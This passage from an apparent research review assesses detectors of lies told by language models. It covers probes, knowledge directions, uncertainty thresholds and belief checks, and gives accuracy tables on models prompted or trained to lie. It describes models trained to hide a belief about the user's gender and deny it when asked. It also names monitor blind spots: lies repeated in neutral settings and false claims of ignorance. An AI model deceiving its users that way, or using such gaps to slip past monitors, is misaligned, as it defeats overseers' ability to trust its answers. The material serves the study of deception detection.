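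These results are promising but don't establish that the direction measures what a model knows. The direction could partly detect the kind of question, because nobody could answer the questions on one side of the comparison, while the benchmark's honest denials concern answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know. An ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.779. On another test, with a version of Mistral trained to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored only 0.440.

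The combined detector had an average AUROC of 0.906 on Llama's five benchmark datasets, compared with 0.899 for the persona direction alone and 0.778 for the ordinary probe. But when Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the combined detector caught 38% of lies, compared with 47% for the persona direction alone.

Thresholds set on everyday answers were also unreliable. When set to flag 1% of everyday answers, the combined detector flagged 7% of honest benchmark answers, and the knowledge direction flagged 23%. The ordinary probe ranked denials of hazardous knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but its threshold was too strict and flagged none of the 139 lies.

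### Checking the belief before raising an alarm

A more direct remedy is to check that the model holds the belief it appears to deny. A developer could ask the question again without the persona or pressure that might cause a lie, sample several answers, and keep the flag only if those answers consistently contradict the original. Von Klinski and colleagues checked default beliefs this way when building their dataset.

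*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a related test for classifying confident wrong answers. It calls an error a semantic illusion if at least one equivalent wording of the question produces the correct answer, because the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. It calls the error a confabulation if no equivalent wording produces the correct answer and the model never expresses uncertainty. This second category would also include a misconception the model always repeats.

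This test alone can't identify lies. A model may answer correctly under one wording and make an innocent mistake under another, so one correct answer is weaker evidence than consistent answers in a neutral setting. Even consistent answers aren't conclusive, since a model with a hidden goal might lie in the neutral setting too.

Cooney shows that researchers can easily overestimate what a model believes. A survey of seven families of models trained to behave deceptively found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. For example, one existing model that was supposed to know the user was female assumed the user was male in 23% of tests on new tasks.

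A better check is to look for the belief in tasks where the model has no reason to hide it. Cooney took models that had been trained to believe the user was female and asked them to translate into French a sentence about a trip to a bakery. One used feminine word endings, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. Across such indirect tasks, the trained models acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another.

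The table compares the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on prompted lies and on these better-verified ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written-out reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That comparison favours it, because Cooney had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Such selection is hard to avoid, because researchers can't show that a model is lying until some method has revealed its contrary belief. The tests therefore exclude lies that no method can reveal.

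### What each remedy would miss

Four remedies could reduce false alarms. Researchers have developed most of them for other purposes, so their cost in missed lies is largely unmeasured.

| Remedy | Alarms it should remove | Lies it could also remove | Tested on lies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-way probe, whose third label is "neither" | Claims the model has no support for | Lies about facts that appear only in the prompt | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested it on statements, not lies |
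| A known-entity filter | Guesses about unfamiliar names | Lies about invented or obscure names | Not directly; the knowledge direction is the closest test |
| An uncertainty threshold | Answers the model is unsure about | Lies that change from one sample to the next | Not as a filter for a lie detector |
| A belief check | Guesses and honest misconceptions | Lies the model repeats during the check, or about things only the original conversation contained | Used to build lie datasets, but not to filter alarms |

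A three-way probe and a known-entity filter add little computation because they need only activations the model has already computed. Both depend on what the model learned in training, so they could miss lies about a confidential merger or a secret instruction. The filter would also fail to remove many false alarms, because models confabulate about familiar names too.

An uncertainty threshold can be even simpler. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared methods for finding false answers in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Simple measures of the model's confidence in its output detected false answers better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. But these measures don't distinguish a lie from a guess. A model told to lie about the capital of Australia might answer Sydney, then Melbourne, then Perth when asked repeatedly, and the variation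 would look like ignorance.

The uncertainty therefore has to be measured without the incentive to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes the two phenomena and defines the probability of hallucination on simple factual questions as

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

where P(truth) is the combined probability of all correct answers under normal conditions. If P(truth) is 0.95 with a neutral prompt but 0.05 when the model is playing a salesperson, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the false answer. If it is 0.05 in both cases, the model may simply not know.

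The belief check uses this comparison directly, so it is the best suited of the four to separating lies from ignorance. It also takes the most computation. With five samples for each of the 579 alarms in the invented example, a developer would need 2,895 extra answers. Detecting lies about the original conversation would need a different check, because a neutral prompt would remove the information that the model is hiding.

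None of these remedies stops a monitor from flagging fiction as lies. If a user asked for a flat-earther's speech, a belief check would confirm that the model represents the Earth as round, so the monitor would still flag the speech. To avoid this, the monitor would have to take the user's request into account.

Filters also can't catch lies that the probe never flagged, including most false claims of ignorance. To catch those, a monitor would have to check whether the model knows the answer whenever it says "I don't know", even if the probe hasn't flagged the response.
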